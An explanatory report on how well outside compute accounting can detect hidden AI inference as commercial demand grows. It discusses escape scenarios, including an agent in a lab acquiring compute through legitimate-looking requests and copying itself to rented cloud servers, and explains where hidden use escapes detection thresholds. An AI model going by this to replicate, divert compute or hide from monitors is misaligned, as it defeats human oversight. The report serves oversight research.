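# How much unexplained AI computing could outside accounting detect while commercial inference grows several-fold a year?

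## What is outside accounting of AI compute, and what would count as an anomaly?

Outside accounting of AI compute means estimating how much AI computing capacity exists, where it is and who uses it, without access to operators' internal records. It relies on company earnings, press reports, satellite images, electricity data and prices. The research organisation Epoch AI does much of this work in public. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes chip counts compiled from earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and media reporting. Researchers and policymakers use such figures to follow the industry, and the figures might also help them look for a hidden deployment, meaning AI inference that people or an AI system run without the knowledge of those who should know of it.

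Training is the stage in which developers build an AI model, and inference is running the trained model to produce output. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token requires a certain amount of arithmetic. AI chips are processors that do many of these operations at once. Developers use them for research, training and inference, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains, so one cannot tell from a chip count alone what the chips are doing.

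Many "copies" of an AI can run on one server, working on separate tasks while sharing one set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. But they also share the server's limit on tokens per second, so twice as many copies working at the same speed need roughly twice the hardware. The amount of hardware per copy differs widely between models.

The usual unit for adding up different chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after a chip made by Nvidia, the largest seller. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is a crude guide to inference, where memory often matters as much as arithmetic. For example, Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100e even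 though it has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80.

### Too large to miss, or too ordinary to notice

Hidden copies have become a less hypothetical worry now that AI agents have been shown to replicate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports a chain of agents copying themselves across machines in different locations. It separates two threats: people who release such agents deliberately, and an agent that replicates on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, breaks replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, deploying onto new computers, obtaining money or compute to run further copies, and keeping access to those computers. Outside accounting can only address the running of more copies, which takes up hardware, because stealing weights has no effect on the world's stock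 of chips.

Some people expect that a population of AI copies large enough to threaten a takeover would leave a footprint too large to miss, because copies need chips, and chips need buildings, electricity, cooling and money. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, an online essay, argues that an escaped AI would have to hide, improve itself and accumulate resources, and that these tasks are incompatible. Large training runs would make the AI too easy to observe, but if it did not improve itself, it would have no advantage over its rivals. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reach a related view in *Signals in the Noise*, which draws on intelligence work and interviews with 14 practitioners. They consider unexpected connections and replication across computing infrastructure the strongest lead on an escaped, power-seeking agent, because it is "grounded in physical resource constraints that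 cannot be fully concealed".

The essay's argument is weaker for inference than for training. A large training run ties many chips together on a single job, but when many copies of a model are working, each server or small group of servers can run independently. That many copies would still need a lot of hardware, so this part of the argument also applies to inference.

The opposing view is that the footprint would look like normal business. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) bases its account of autonomous replication partly on work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Citing Segerie and Gedeon, it argues that a system that had replicated could spread across global infrastructure, hide its operations and resist shutdown. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a developer might not notice the escape, and that by the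 time it did, smaller, more efficient copies might already be running elsewhere.

Those arguments depend on stealth and dispersal. Commercial growth is a separate reason that an AI's computing could go unnoticed, even if the AI doesn't try to hide it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much capacity in 2025 as in 2024. With growth this fast, a big new block of demand that would stand out in a static industry may look like another customer.

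The same amount of computing can be easy to notice at one site and hard to find when it is spread across many. A data center running a million H100 chips at full load would draw about 1.4 gigawatts, assuming 700 watts per chip and Epoch AI's rule that a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. That is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, so the building would be hard to miss. But a million H100s is also just 5% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the main chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. If those chips were spread across many ordinary data centers, an observer would have to detect them in the industry totals, which have errors of their own.

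### The account and its residual

The arithmetic behind any such search is one line:

**estimated capacity = explained use + residual**

Estimated capacity is the total that outsiders believe exists. Explained use is the part they can assign to a known owner, site or user, even if nobody has checked what the chips compute. The residual is the rest. Whether chips count as explained can depend on whether the analyst looks for an owner or a user, because the same chips can have a known owner and an unknown user.

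Residuals often arise even when no computing is hidden, partly because of estimation error. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales by dividing the company's revenue by estimated average prices. Through October 2025, this method gave 2.54 million Blackwell-generation chips, about 15% fewer than the 3 million Nvidia's chief executive had disclosed. For the older Hopper generation, the estimate was slightly above the disclosed figure. Underestimating supply is the worse error when looking for hidden use, because it shrinks the residual and could cancel a real one. Epoch AI also leaves out several smaller chip families, which it believes make up less than 10% of the world's stock. On a base of 20 million H100e, that could still be as many as 2 million.

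Delays also create a gap between chips sold and chips in use. Chip vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, who may be a company that assembles servers, and Epoch AI notes that installation after delivery can take further weeks or months. It estimates that more than 10 million H100e were sold in 2025, or over 800,000 a month on average. A two-month delay would therefore leave more than 1.6 million H100e sold but not yet working, even if no company were hiding anything.

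Some AI chips belong to owners whom nobody has listed. Epoch AI assigns chips to the largest technology companies and puts a significant minority under "Other", without a full breakdown. This category includes dozens of small cloud companies, firms that buy their own hardware, research laboratories and government-backed projects. Epoch AI also estimates how many Nvidia chips reached mainland China in violation of US export controls, but leaves them out of its standard view. Those chips are hidden because smuggling them is a customs offence, so their concealment is not evidence of a rogue AI.

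An analyst should therefore expect to find a residual of a million or two H100e. It becomes an anomaly when it is larger than the innocent causes would normally produce, or when it changes in a way they do not explain. An analyst can look for an anomaly in two ways. A balance test compares supply with explained use at a single moment. A trend test compares the latest total with the baseline, the amount of legitimate computing that past growth would predict. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm when nothing is hidden. Its detection threshold is the smallest hidden amount it would catch with a chosen probability, at a chosen false-alarm rate.

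Growth makes both tests less precise. In a trend test, a small error in the estimated growth rate becomes a large error in the expected total. In a balance test, the problem is delays, because the faster sales rise, the more hardware is in transit or awaiting installation.

### Three places where hidden use could sit

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared computing into two jobs. The first is to check that no actor has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips, and the second is to check that operators can account for the use of known data centers. For outside accounting, it helps to split the second job again, because an outside customer who rents capacity leaves different records from an insider who diverts it.

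Case (a) is hardware at a site nobody has listed. Comparing chips sold with chips at listed sites could reveal that such hardware exists. Investigators could then look for it using satellite and thermal images, electricity data and customs records. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) group these with other methods that a government can use without the other side's consent. They caution that coarse energy measurements may catch only large violations.

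Secret data centers are also hard to identify because many legitimate sites are unlisted. In early 2026, Epoch AI's map of large AI data centers still covered less than half of the estimated world AI capacity, and presumably almost all of the rest was legitimate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to trying to detect secret data centers, partly because few companies make up the supply chain.

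In case (b) an apparently ordinary customer rents the capacity. The chip sale, the building and the owner may all be correctly recorded. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so an account by owner would show no residual. An account by user could in principle do better. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives estimates for five leading developers, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use, so a very large user with almost no chips of its own is not unusual. Cloud revenue, usage figures and rental prices might show that total demand had risen by more than the known users could account for, but only the provider's customer and payment records could tie the excess to a particular customer.

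The customer in case (b) could buy a model's output by the token instead of renting chips. Bollinger and colleagues point out that an agent working this way would not have to steal its own weights or acquire hardware for training. They regard network traffic to the few large inference providers as the most reliable structural point of detection now available, but rate the feasibility of monitoring it as only medium. To observers who can't see that traffic, the purchase would appear as sales growth at a company whose sales were already growing.

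Case (c) is capacity that someone, or an AI system, diverts inside a known operator's fleet. The records of sale, site, owner and even principal user can all be accurate in this case. Google's chips serve its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers, and the company does not publish the split. Epoch AI says it cannot even rank the main uses of the big cloud companies' compute by size. An outsider might in principle notice a data center drawing more power than its known business seemed to require, or a company producing less output per chip than its competitors. Both signs also have ordinary explanations, such as a new training run or inefficient software. The records that could show whether capacity was diverted are the operator's own logs of which job ran on which chip, and at whose request.

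### What operators can see and outsiders cannot

A cloud company has private records of its customers' accounts, their bills, the jobs on its machines and the data entering and leaving them. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that these records would probably contain the most consequential signs of an AI outside human control. They rate the feasibility of spotting unexpected connections or replication as low, but high for an investigator with regulatory access. In their hypothetical escape, an AI agent inside a laboratory obtains extra computing through requests that look legitimate, then copies itself to outside cloud servers, moving from case (c) to case (b). The laboratory's researchers eventually notice anomalous resource consumption, which an outsider watching chip sales could not have seen.

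The same subtraction is much more precise with inside access. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips have done, lets a verifier check the entries, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Because capacity is counted rather than estimated, most of the innocent causes of a residual no longer apply. Baker and colleagues design their inspection regime around uses of thousands of chips over several months, whereas delivery delays alone can add more than a million H100e to an outsider's residual. They list satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to methods that rely on the chips, devices attached to them, or the people who work with them.

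Much of that inspection regime does not exist yet, and it was designed to address other concerns. Wasil and colleagues focus on unauthorised training and unauthorised data centers, and leave detecting unauthorised inference to future work. Scher and Thiergart say inference is difficult to monitor because a verifier would have to know about all of it.

Inside records also belong to the operator. They are a good defence against a customer or an AI system that deceives the operator, provided that the AI cannot alter them. But if the operator is hiding the computing, they are a poor defence unless someone else can check the entries. An estimate that starts from Nvidia's revenue is far less precise, but it does not depend on what the operator reports.

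## How fast and how unevenly does ordinary inference grow?

A trend test needs a baseline, but there is no direct count of the world's inference. A partial substitute is the number of tokens Google says its AI models process. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), gave three monthly totals: 9.7 trillion tokens in spring 2024, roughly 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) in May 2026. The Decoder reported two totals that Google released in between, over 980 trillion for June 2025 (*Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total*) and 1.3 quadrillion by October (*Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*).

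| Date of count | Tokens a month | Average monthly growth since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 9.7 trillion | |
| May 2025 | about 480 trillion | about 38% |
| June 2025 | over 980 trillion | over 100% |
| October 2025 | over 1.3 quadrillion | about 7% |
| May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion | about 14% |

A quantity that grows by a factor of G in a year has an average compound growth rate of G^(1/12) − 1 a month. Google's token count grew about sevenfold between May 2025 and May 2026, an average of 18% a month. But the count doubled in the first month, then rose by about 7% a month until October and about 14% a month from then until May.

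A newer count covers only Google's API, through which other companies' software uses its models. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's results that this traffic was 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, and that the next four quarterly figures were 10, 16, 22 and nearly 32 billion. Traffic thus grew more than fourfold in a year, or about 13% a month. The last three months alone added some 10 billion tokens a minute, or about 430 trillion a month, which is slightly less than all of Google's products together processed in May 2025.

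Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate by Exponential View, a technology newsletter, that all providers process about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, roughly four times Google's traffic. The paper puts the growth of both totals at around tenfold a year, compared with sevenfold in Google's own May figures.

### Hardware has grown more slowly

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity in electrical power over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so its power capacity roughly tripled each year. Newer chips do more computing per watt, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled each year.

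The rest of the industry grew more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's stock of AI compute, measured in H100 equivalents, tripled in 2025, and that 2.7 times as much new capacity was installed that year as in 2024. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

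| Measure | Period | Growth in a year | Average growth a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's tokens, all products | May 2025 to May 2026 | about 7x | 18% |
| Google's API tokens | third quarter 2025 to third quarter 2026 | about 4.5x | 13% |
| OpenAI's power capacity | 2025 | about 3x | 10% |
| World stock of AI compute | 2025 | about 3x | 10% |
| New world capacity per quarter | since 2024 | about 2.5x | 8% |

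Epoch AI's estimate of total sales rose from about 16 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025 to about 20 million in the fourth, an average increase of 1.3 million a month, or a little under 8%. That monthly increase was slightly more than the capacity Anthropic was using for all its work at the time, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

In the last two rows of the table, the stock is every chip sold so far, and the quarterly additions are only the new ones. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, about 13 million of those were new, so two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity was less than a year old. When additions grow at a constant rate, the stock's growth rate gradually approaches that rate. But the stock started from a small base, so it has been growing faster than the additions. Epoch AI earlier put the stock's average growth since 2022 at about 3.3 times a year.

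These published growth rates for the same industry lead to very different forecasts for the end of 2026. If additions in 2026 were 2.5 times those of 2025, the total stock would reach about 53 million H100e. If the stock itself grew 3.3 times during the year, it would reach 66 million. The difference is about 13 million H100e, as much as the whole industry added in 2025.

It is also hard to tell whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Other suppliers follow different schedules. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice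 as much as in the second. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful ones.

Higher volume and a newer product at one supplier together added about a million H100e to world shipments in a single quarter. The published figures may smooth out some other jumps, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* assumes a constant rate of sales within each reporting period when a company's periods do not match calendar quarters.

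### Why tokens, revenue and hardware grow at different rates

Two approximate equations connect the three:

**chips needed = tokens × work per token ÷ work each chip can do**

**revenue = tokens × average price per token**

If tokens grow sevenfold while chips grow threefold, the chips needed per token must have fallen by more than half, unless the company had spare chips to begin with or moved some over from other work. Several things can change that ratio, some of them within weeks.

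The Decoder attributes much of the mid-2025 jump in Google's token count to reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. It cites the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens as its previous version. If 6% of requests moved to a model that used 17 times as many tokens, and the number of users and everything else stayed the same, the count would roughly double (0.94 + 0.06 × 17 = 1.96).

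Google is very unlikely to have doubled its chips in that month, since the world's stock was growing by about 10% a month. It may have had spare capacity or served the extra tokens with small models. Either way, an observer who estimated hardware from the token count would have seen a large anomaly with an innocent explanation.

The Decoder concludes that Google's token count mostly measures computing load rather than usage. Even as a measure of computing load it is rough, because some tokens take far more work than others. A model first processes the whole input at once, and the speed of this step depends mainly on how much arithmetic the chips can do. It then generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory again, along with stored data about all the text so far, so memory speed is usually the limit. As the text gets longer,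 each token requires more data and computation.

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6, a large openly available model. It adjusted the calculation to fit 111 real test runs of a closely related model. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, the chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, which are typical of AI coding agents, they could produce 6 billion. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, they could produce only 500 million, one-fortieth of the output with 8,000-token inputs.

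Software improves the ratio too. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 without new chips. Providers can also move customers to smaller models as these become good enough. By one Epoch AI estimate, the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

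Google's savings have been smaller but still large. In *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai said the company cut the unit cost of serving its Gemini models by 78% over 2025. If that saving applied to every token, serving seven times as many tokens would cost only about 1.5 times as much. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that Google had cut the cost of its core AI responses in Search by more than 30% since moving them to Gemini 3.

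The chips are also improving in ways that H100e does not capture, since it counts only peak operations per second. The total memory bandwidth of AI chips, the rate at which they can move data in and out of memory, has grown 4.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold in H100e. An H100e sold in late 2026 could therefore run considerably more agent work, on average, than one sold a year earlier, and a residual that stayed the same size in H100e could run a growing number of AI copies.

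Revenue grows at a different rate from tokens or hardware because prices change. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o was four to six times cheaper at launch than GPT-4. Many subscriptions have kept the same price, so a subscriber who uses twice as many tokens may pay nothing extra. Google's cloud business took in $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 103% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google's API tokens more than quadrupled over the same period. That comparison is loose because the cloud business also sells many services that don't involve Google's AI models. The growth rate also depends heavily on which revenue figure an analyst uses. In the first quarter of 2026, the cloud business's total revenue rose 63%, but its revenue from products built on Google's generative AI models rose nearly 800%.

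Hardware is the most direct of the three measures for a trend test, because hidden copies would occupy chips whatever their output was worth. A test based on tokens would have to convert tokens into chips. That conversion depends on which models are in use and how long their inputs are, and outsiders mostly do not know either.

Demand has also been growing faster than the industry can supply it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity for a model of fixed size was growing 3.4 times a year, while its rough indicators of token demand were growing about tenfold. It called the estimates highly uncertain, partly because falling costs and smaller models also affect demand. But Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that Google was still "supply constrained" in July, even though its API traffic had risen from 16 to 22 billion tokens a minute in a quarter. During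 such a shortage, commercial customers quickly fill new capacity, so heavily loaded chips are normal and not evidence of a hidden user.

### Jumps, pauses and daily swings

Individual companies grow much less smoothly than the industry does. Anthropic's annualized revenue (its current revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or almost 50% a month. The company had grown about tenfold in 2025, or 21% a month, so a forecast based on that year's growth would have been far too low. By May, Epoch AI was citing reports that the figure was approaching $45 billion.

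By contrast, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months, The Wall Street Journal reported. Analysts who extended either company's recent trend by a few months would have been badly wrong, too high for OpenAI and too low for the other, for reasons unrelated to hidden computing.

Anthropic's compute spending also rose quickly, though not in step with its revenue. Epoch AI cites reports that the company would double this spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Epoch later estimated nearly $10 billion for the third. It puts longer-run growth in compute spending at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and about threefold for OpenAI.

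Some of these jumps involve no new chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor. Colossus 1 is a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e that had belonged to the AI company xAI. When compute is counted by user, a deal like this adds a large block to one company's total at once without changing the world's stock.

Use inside companies can grow even faster. Google's AI tools for its own developers processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion a day by May, a sixfold increase in about two months. This growth involved no new customers or sales, and outsiders know about it because Pichai mentioned it in a speech. Internal use seems to be growing quickly at OpenAI too. According to Epoch AI, its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month.

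Google's internal use of three trillion tokens a day, or about 90 trillion a month, was still only 3% of the company's total in May. But that is more than nine times what all of Google's products processed in a month two years earlier. Internal growth this fast is a serious problem for anyone looking for diverted capacity inside a known company (case (c)), because outsiders can see almost none of the legitimate growth.

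Very large customers have become common too. By April 2026, 330 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the previous 12 months, and 35 of them had passed 10 trillion. The number above a trillion rose to more than 375 in May and nearly 500 in July. Another customer of this size would hardly stand out, even to Google. Some companies use far more. Epoch AI cites a figure of 60 trillion tokens in one month for Meta's 85,000 employees, about six times what Google's models processed in a month in spring 2024.

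Demand also varies within the day. Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas during peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at quieter times, which suggests that its load is uneven. If the load on a service halved every night, the daily swing would be as large as nine months of growth at 2.5 times a year. Other swings follow events and product launches. Google's search engine had its highest usage ever during the 2026 football World Cup, and the number of people making videos in the Gemini app each day rose by 40% in the two months after Google released a new video model.

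Monthly and quarterly totals average out most of the daily swings, so the swings matter little for a test based on chip sales. They matter much more for an observer who has only a brief reading, such as a single thermal image of a data center, because a site that looks unusually busy may be at its daily peak.

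## How large must unexplained use be before a test can flag it?

A balance test usually shows some residual even when nothing is hidden, so an analyst has to set the alarm line high enough that ordinary errors rarely push the residual over it. The detection threshold is higher than the alarm line because errors can also make a hidden deployment look smaller than it is.

### From the alarm line to the threshold

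Delays, unlisted owners and omitted chips leave an innocent residual, which the analyst can estimate in advance and subtract to get the excess. When nothing is hidden, the excess should be near zero, and its standard error is the typical distance that chance errors push it from zero. If many small, separate errors contribute, the excess roughly follows a bell curve, and when nothing is hidden it is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero only 5% of the time. An analyst who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate therefore sets the alarm line at 1.645 standard errors, a multiplier called the z-value.

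A hidden deployment shifts the whole curve upward by the amount hidden. If that amount is exactly 1.645 standard errors, the middle of the curve lies on the alarm line, and chance errors will pull the excess below the line half the time. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the middle of the curve must lie another 1.645 standard errors above the line. In general:

**detection threshold = (z for the false-alarm rate + z for the detection probability) × standard error of the residual**

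With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection rate, the detection threshold is 3.29 times the standard error. Suppose the standard error is 5% of 20 million H100e, or 1 million. The test then raises an alarm when the residual is about 1.6 million H100e above what innocent use would be expected to leave, and unexplained use must reach about 3.3 million H100e to be detected 95% of the time.

| Hidden use (H100e) | Chance of an alarm |
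|---|---|
| none | 5% |
| 0.5 million | 13% |
| 1 million | 26% |
| 1.6 million | about 50% |
| 2 million | 64% |
| 3 million | 91% |
| 3.3 million | 95% |

The test may still flag an amount below the threshold, but an observer can't count on it. The lack of a flag is also weak evidence that nothing is hidden, since the test would miss 1 million hidden H100e about three times in four.

Nuclear inspectors developed this kind of accounting to check for missing plutonium. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes a calculation for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant that used the same multiplier. With a measurement error of 1%, the threshold was 246 kilograms a year, more than 30 times the 8 kilograms that inspectors aim to detect.

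The false-alarm and detection rates are conventions. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) uses 90% detection instead of 95%, which lowers the multiplier to 2.93 and would lower the threshold in the example above to 2.9 million H100e. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% while keeping 95% detection would raise the threshold to 4 million, and accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% would lower it to 2.5 million. Lyman argued that nuclear inspectors should tolerate more false alarms in return for a better chance of catching a theft. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calls the detection goal largely a political decision. The goal depends on what a potential evader stands to gain and lose, because someone who expects a great benefit will accept a higher risk of getting caught.

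When a published estimate gives a 90% confidence interval for the residual, the width of that interval equals the threshold for 5% false alarms and 95% detection. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, or 3.29 in all, which is also the size of the threshold. If an analyst says the innocent residual is probably between 2 and 6 million H100e, the threshold is about 4 million H100e.

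These calculations assume that the analyst knows the standard error, which is itself an estimate. If the analyst believes it is 1 million H100e but it is actually 1.6 million, an alarm line meant to give 5% false alarms will give about 15%. Nuclear inspectors can test their instruments on samples of known weight, but analysts of AI chips have to wait for a company to disclose a total before they can check their estimates, as Nvidia's chief executive did in 2025. Large jumps with innocent causes are also more common in this industry than a bell curve would predict, so the real false-alarm rate is probably higher than the calculated one.

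### What growth does to a balance test

Growth affects a balance test only indirectly, through errors that scale with the total and through delays. If the world's chips tripled overnight and the analyst could assign every new one to a user, supply and explained use would rise by the same amount and the residual would not change.

Many errors grow in proportion to the total being estimated. If a company's average chip price is wrong by 5%, the estimate of its chip sales will be wrong by about 5% whether it sold a million chips or ten million. If the stock grows from 20 million to 60 million H100e and the standard error stays at 5%, that error will grow from 1 million to 3 million H100e. The threshold will rise from 3.3 million to 9.9 million, about half of everything sold by the end of 2025. The chance of flagging a hidden deployment of 3.3 million would fall from 95% to 29%. To keep the threshold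 at 3.3 million, analysts would have to cut their standard error from 5% to about 1.7%.

Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) points out the same effect in reprocessing plants, where the accounting error is a fixed percentage of the fuel processed. A plant ten times larger could lose the same amount of plutonium unnoticed in about a month instead of a year.

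Delays matter because the analyst knows them only roughly. Epoch AI estimates that if chips took one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running. If they took two quarters, only about 12 million were. The innocent gap is therefore 4 million in one case and 8 million in the other. An analyst who knew the delay exactly could subtract the gap, but one who doesn't is left with an error of roughly this size:

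**error from delays = chips sold per month × uncertainty about the delay in months**

When sales are 1.3 million H100e a month, an uncertainty of one month adds an error of 1.3 million H100e. The 5% error from the first example is 1 million. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the standard error is √(1² + 1.3²), or about 1.6 million, and the threshold is 5.4 million. If monthly sales then grew 2.5-fold in a year, an uncertainty of one month would add an error of more than 3 million.

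The installation delay can also change while the analyst is measuring. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year reported that it happened "within weeks". If the whole industry sped up like this, the residual would shrink, which could offset the increase from a real hidden deployment.

A balance test works much better where there is no delay and the meters are good. Parshall describes one for the electricity grid, in which the power entering a branch must equal the total recorded by the meters downstream, apart from small losses. In data from the Caltech campus, the noise in this comparison was 3.6 to 5.3 kilowatts. Treating that noise as the standard error gives a detection threshold of 12 to 17 kilowatts. A cluster of 16 H100s with its cooling draws about 26 kilowatts, so an analyst could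 expect to notice one switching on.

### What growth does to a trend test

An error in the growth forecast produces an equal error in the result of a trend test. Suppose the stock is 20 million H100e and might grow 2.5-fold or threefold in a year, to 50 million or 60 million. If the analyst expects 50 million and legitimate growth produces 60 million, the test shows an excess of 10 million with nothing hidden. An analyst who expects 60 million when legitimate growth produces only 50 million would miss 10 million hidden H100e, because they would bring the total exactly to the forecast.

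Published uncertainty about growth is at least this large. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's earlier growth estimate of 3.3-fold a year had a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If capacity starts at 20 million H100e, that interval implies 54 to 82 million a year later. By the shortcut above, uncertainty about growth alone would put the threshold at about 28 million H100e, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

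Even that interval may be too narrow for a forecast, since it describes average past growth, and growth can change. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives 2.6-fold growth for the year to late 2026, just below the bottom of the interval. At that rate, 20 million H100e would become 52 million, while the older rate predicts 66 million. An analyst who relied on the older rate could have missed a hidden deployment of 14 million H100e, because it would only have raised the total to the forecast. Epoch AI's data also show a possible further slowdown since 2024, but it is too small to establish. A hidden deployment that changed the total by a similar amount would also be too small to establish.

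*SNIF*, a proposal for finding secret nuclear reactors by the neutrinos they emit, shows why more data may not help. Its detector would count events and compare them with the expected background. *SNIF* (2010) puts the alarm line at:

**background + z × √(background + (uncertainty in the background)²)**

The first term under the root is chance variation in the count, and the second is uncertainty about the expected background. If the expected background is 10,000 events, chance variation is about 100. A 5% uncertainty in the background is another 500, and the two combine under the root to about 510. Counting for longer reduces chance variation as a percentage but does not reduce the 5% uncertainty. In a trend test for AI computing, the background is the forecast of total legitimate use, and measuring today's total more precisely does little to improve that forecast.

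However small the errors are, a trend test also can't detect hidden use that stays a constant share of the total, because it grows as fast as everything else. Suppose 1 million of 20 million H100e are hidden, and a year later 3 million of 60 million are. The total has tripled, just as it would have with nothing hidden. A balance test could in principle still find the 3 million if its threshold were low enough.

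Hidden use that grows faster than the rest of the industry raises the overall growth rate, but slowly. If 200,000 of 20 million H100e are hidden and grow tenfold a year while the rest triples, then after one year 2 million are hidden and the total has grown 3.07-fold. After the second year, 20 million are hidden, as many as the whole world had at the start, but the total has grown 3.23-fold that year, which is still an ordinary rate for this industry.

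Sudden jumps are easier to see, because uncertainty about growth has less time to build up. Over a single quarter, 20 million H100e would grow to 25.1 million at 2.5-fold a year and to 26.3 million at threefold. The forecasts differ by only 1.2 million, so a jump of 5 million would be conspicuous. But the analyst has to notice it promptly, because once the new total is used in the next forecast, the jump becomes part of the baseline.

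All of this assumes that the hidden deployment adds chips to the total. If a hidden user rents existing chips during a shortage, another customer cannot use them, and neither the total nor its growth changes.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Suppose an analyst estimates the capacity of 100 sites, each with about 100,000 H100e, with a standard error of 20% at each site. If the errors are independent, the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, and the standard error of the 10 million H100e total is 200,000, or 2%. But if one mistaken assumption makes every estimate 20% too high, the errors don't cancel, and the total is wrong by 2 million. Adding more sites reduces the independent error as a percentage of the total, but the shared error stays at 20%.

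The uncertainty in estimates of who uses AI computing depends on whether their errors are independent. Epoch AI's median estimates for five leading developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Judging by the widths of the published intervals, the standard error of that sum would be about 0.7 million if the five errors were independent and 1.4 million if they were perfectly correlated.

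Some of these errors are probably correlated, because analysts reuse the same conversion factors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts OpenAI's megawatts into chips by multiplying the power of each server by an uncertain factor for other equipment. If an analyst set this factor too low for every site, they would underestimate the power each chip needs and overestimate the number of chips, which would overstate explained use and shrink the residual. With 16 million H100e in operation, a shared error of 5% would amount to 800,000 H100e.

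An error can do less harm if it affects both supply and explained use, because most of it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For example, if the analyst counts the same type of chip in both, a wrong H100e rating inflates or deflates both figures. The error doesn't cancel this way if the supply figure comes from revenue and the use figure from electricity, because each then depends on a different conversion.

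Sandia Labs' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide to software for nuclear material accounting, covers a similar case, in which the same instrument measures a stock at two dates. If the stock stays about the same size, an error that persists between the dates mostly cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. If the stock grows, less of the error cancels. For example, if an instrument reads 5% too high and the stock goes from 20 million to 60 million, the readings are 21 million and 63 million. The measured increase is 42 million instead of 40 million, an error of 2 million.

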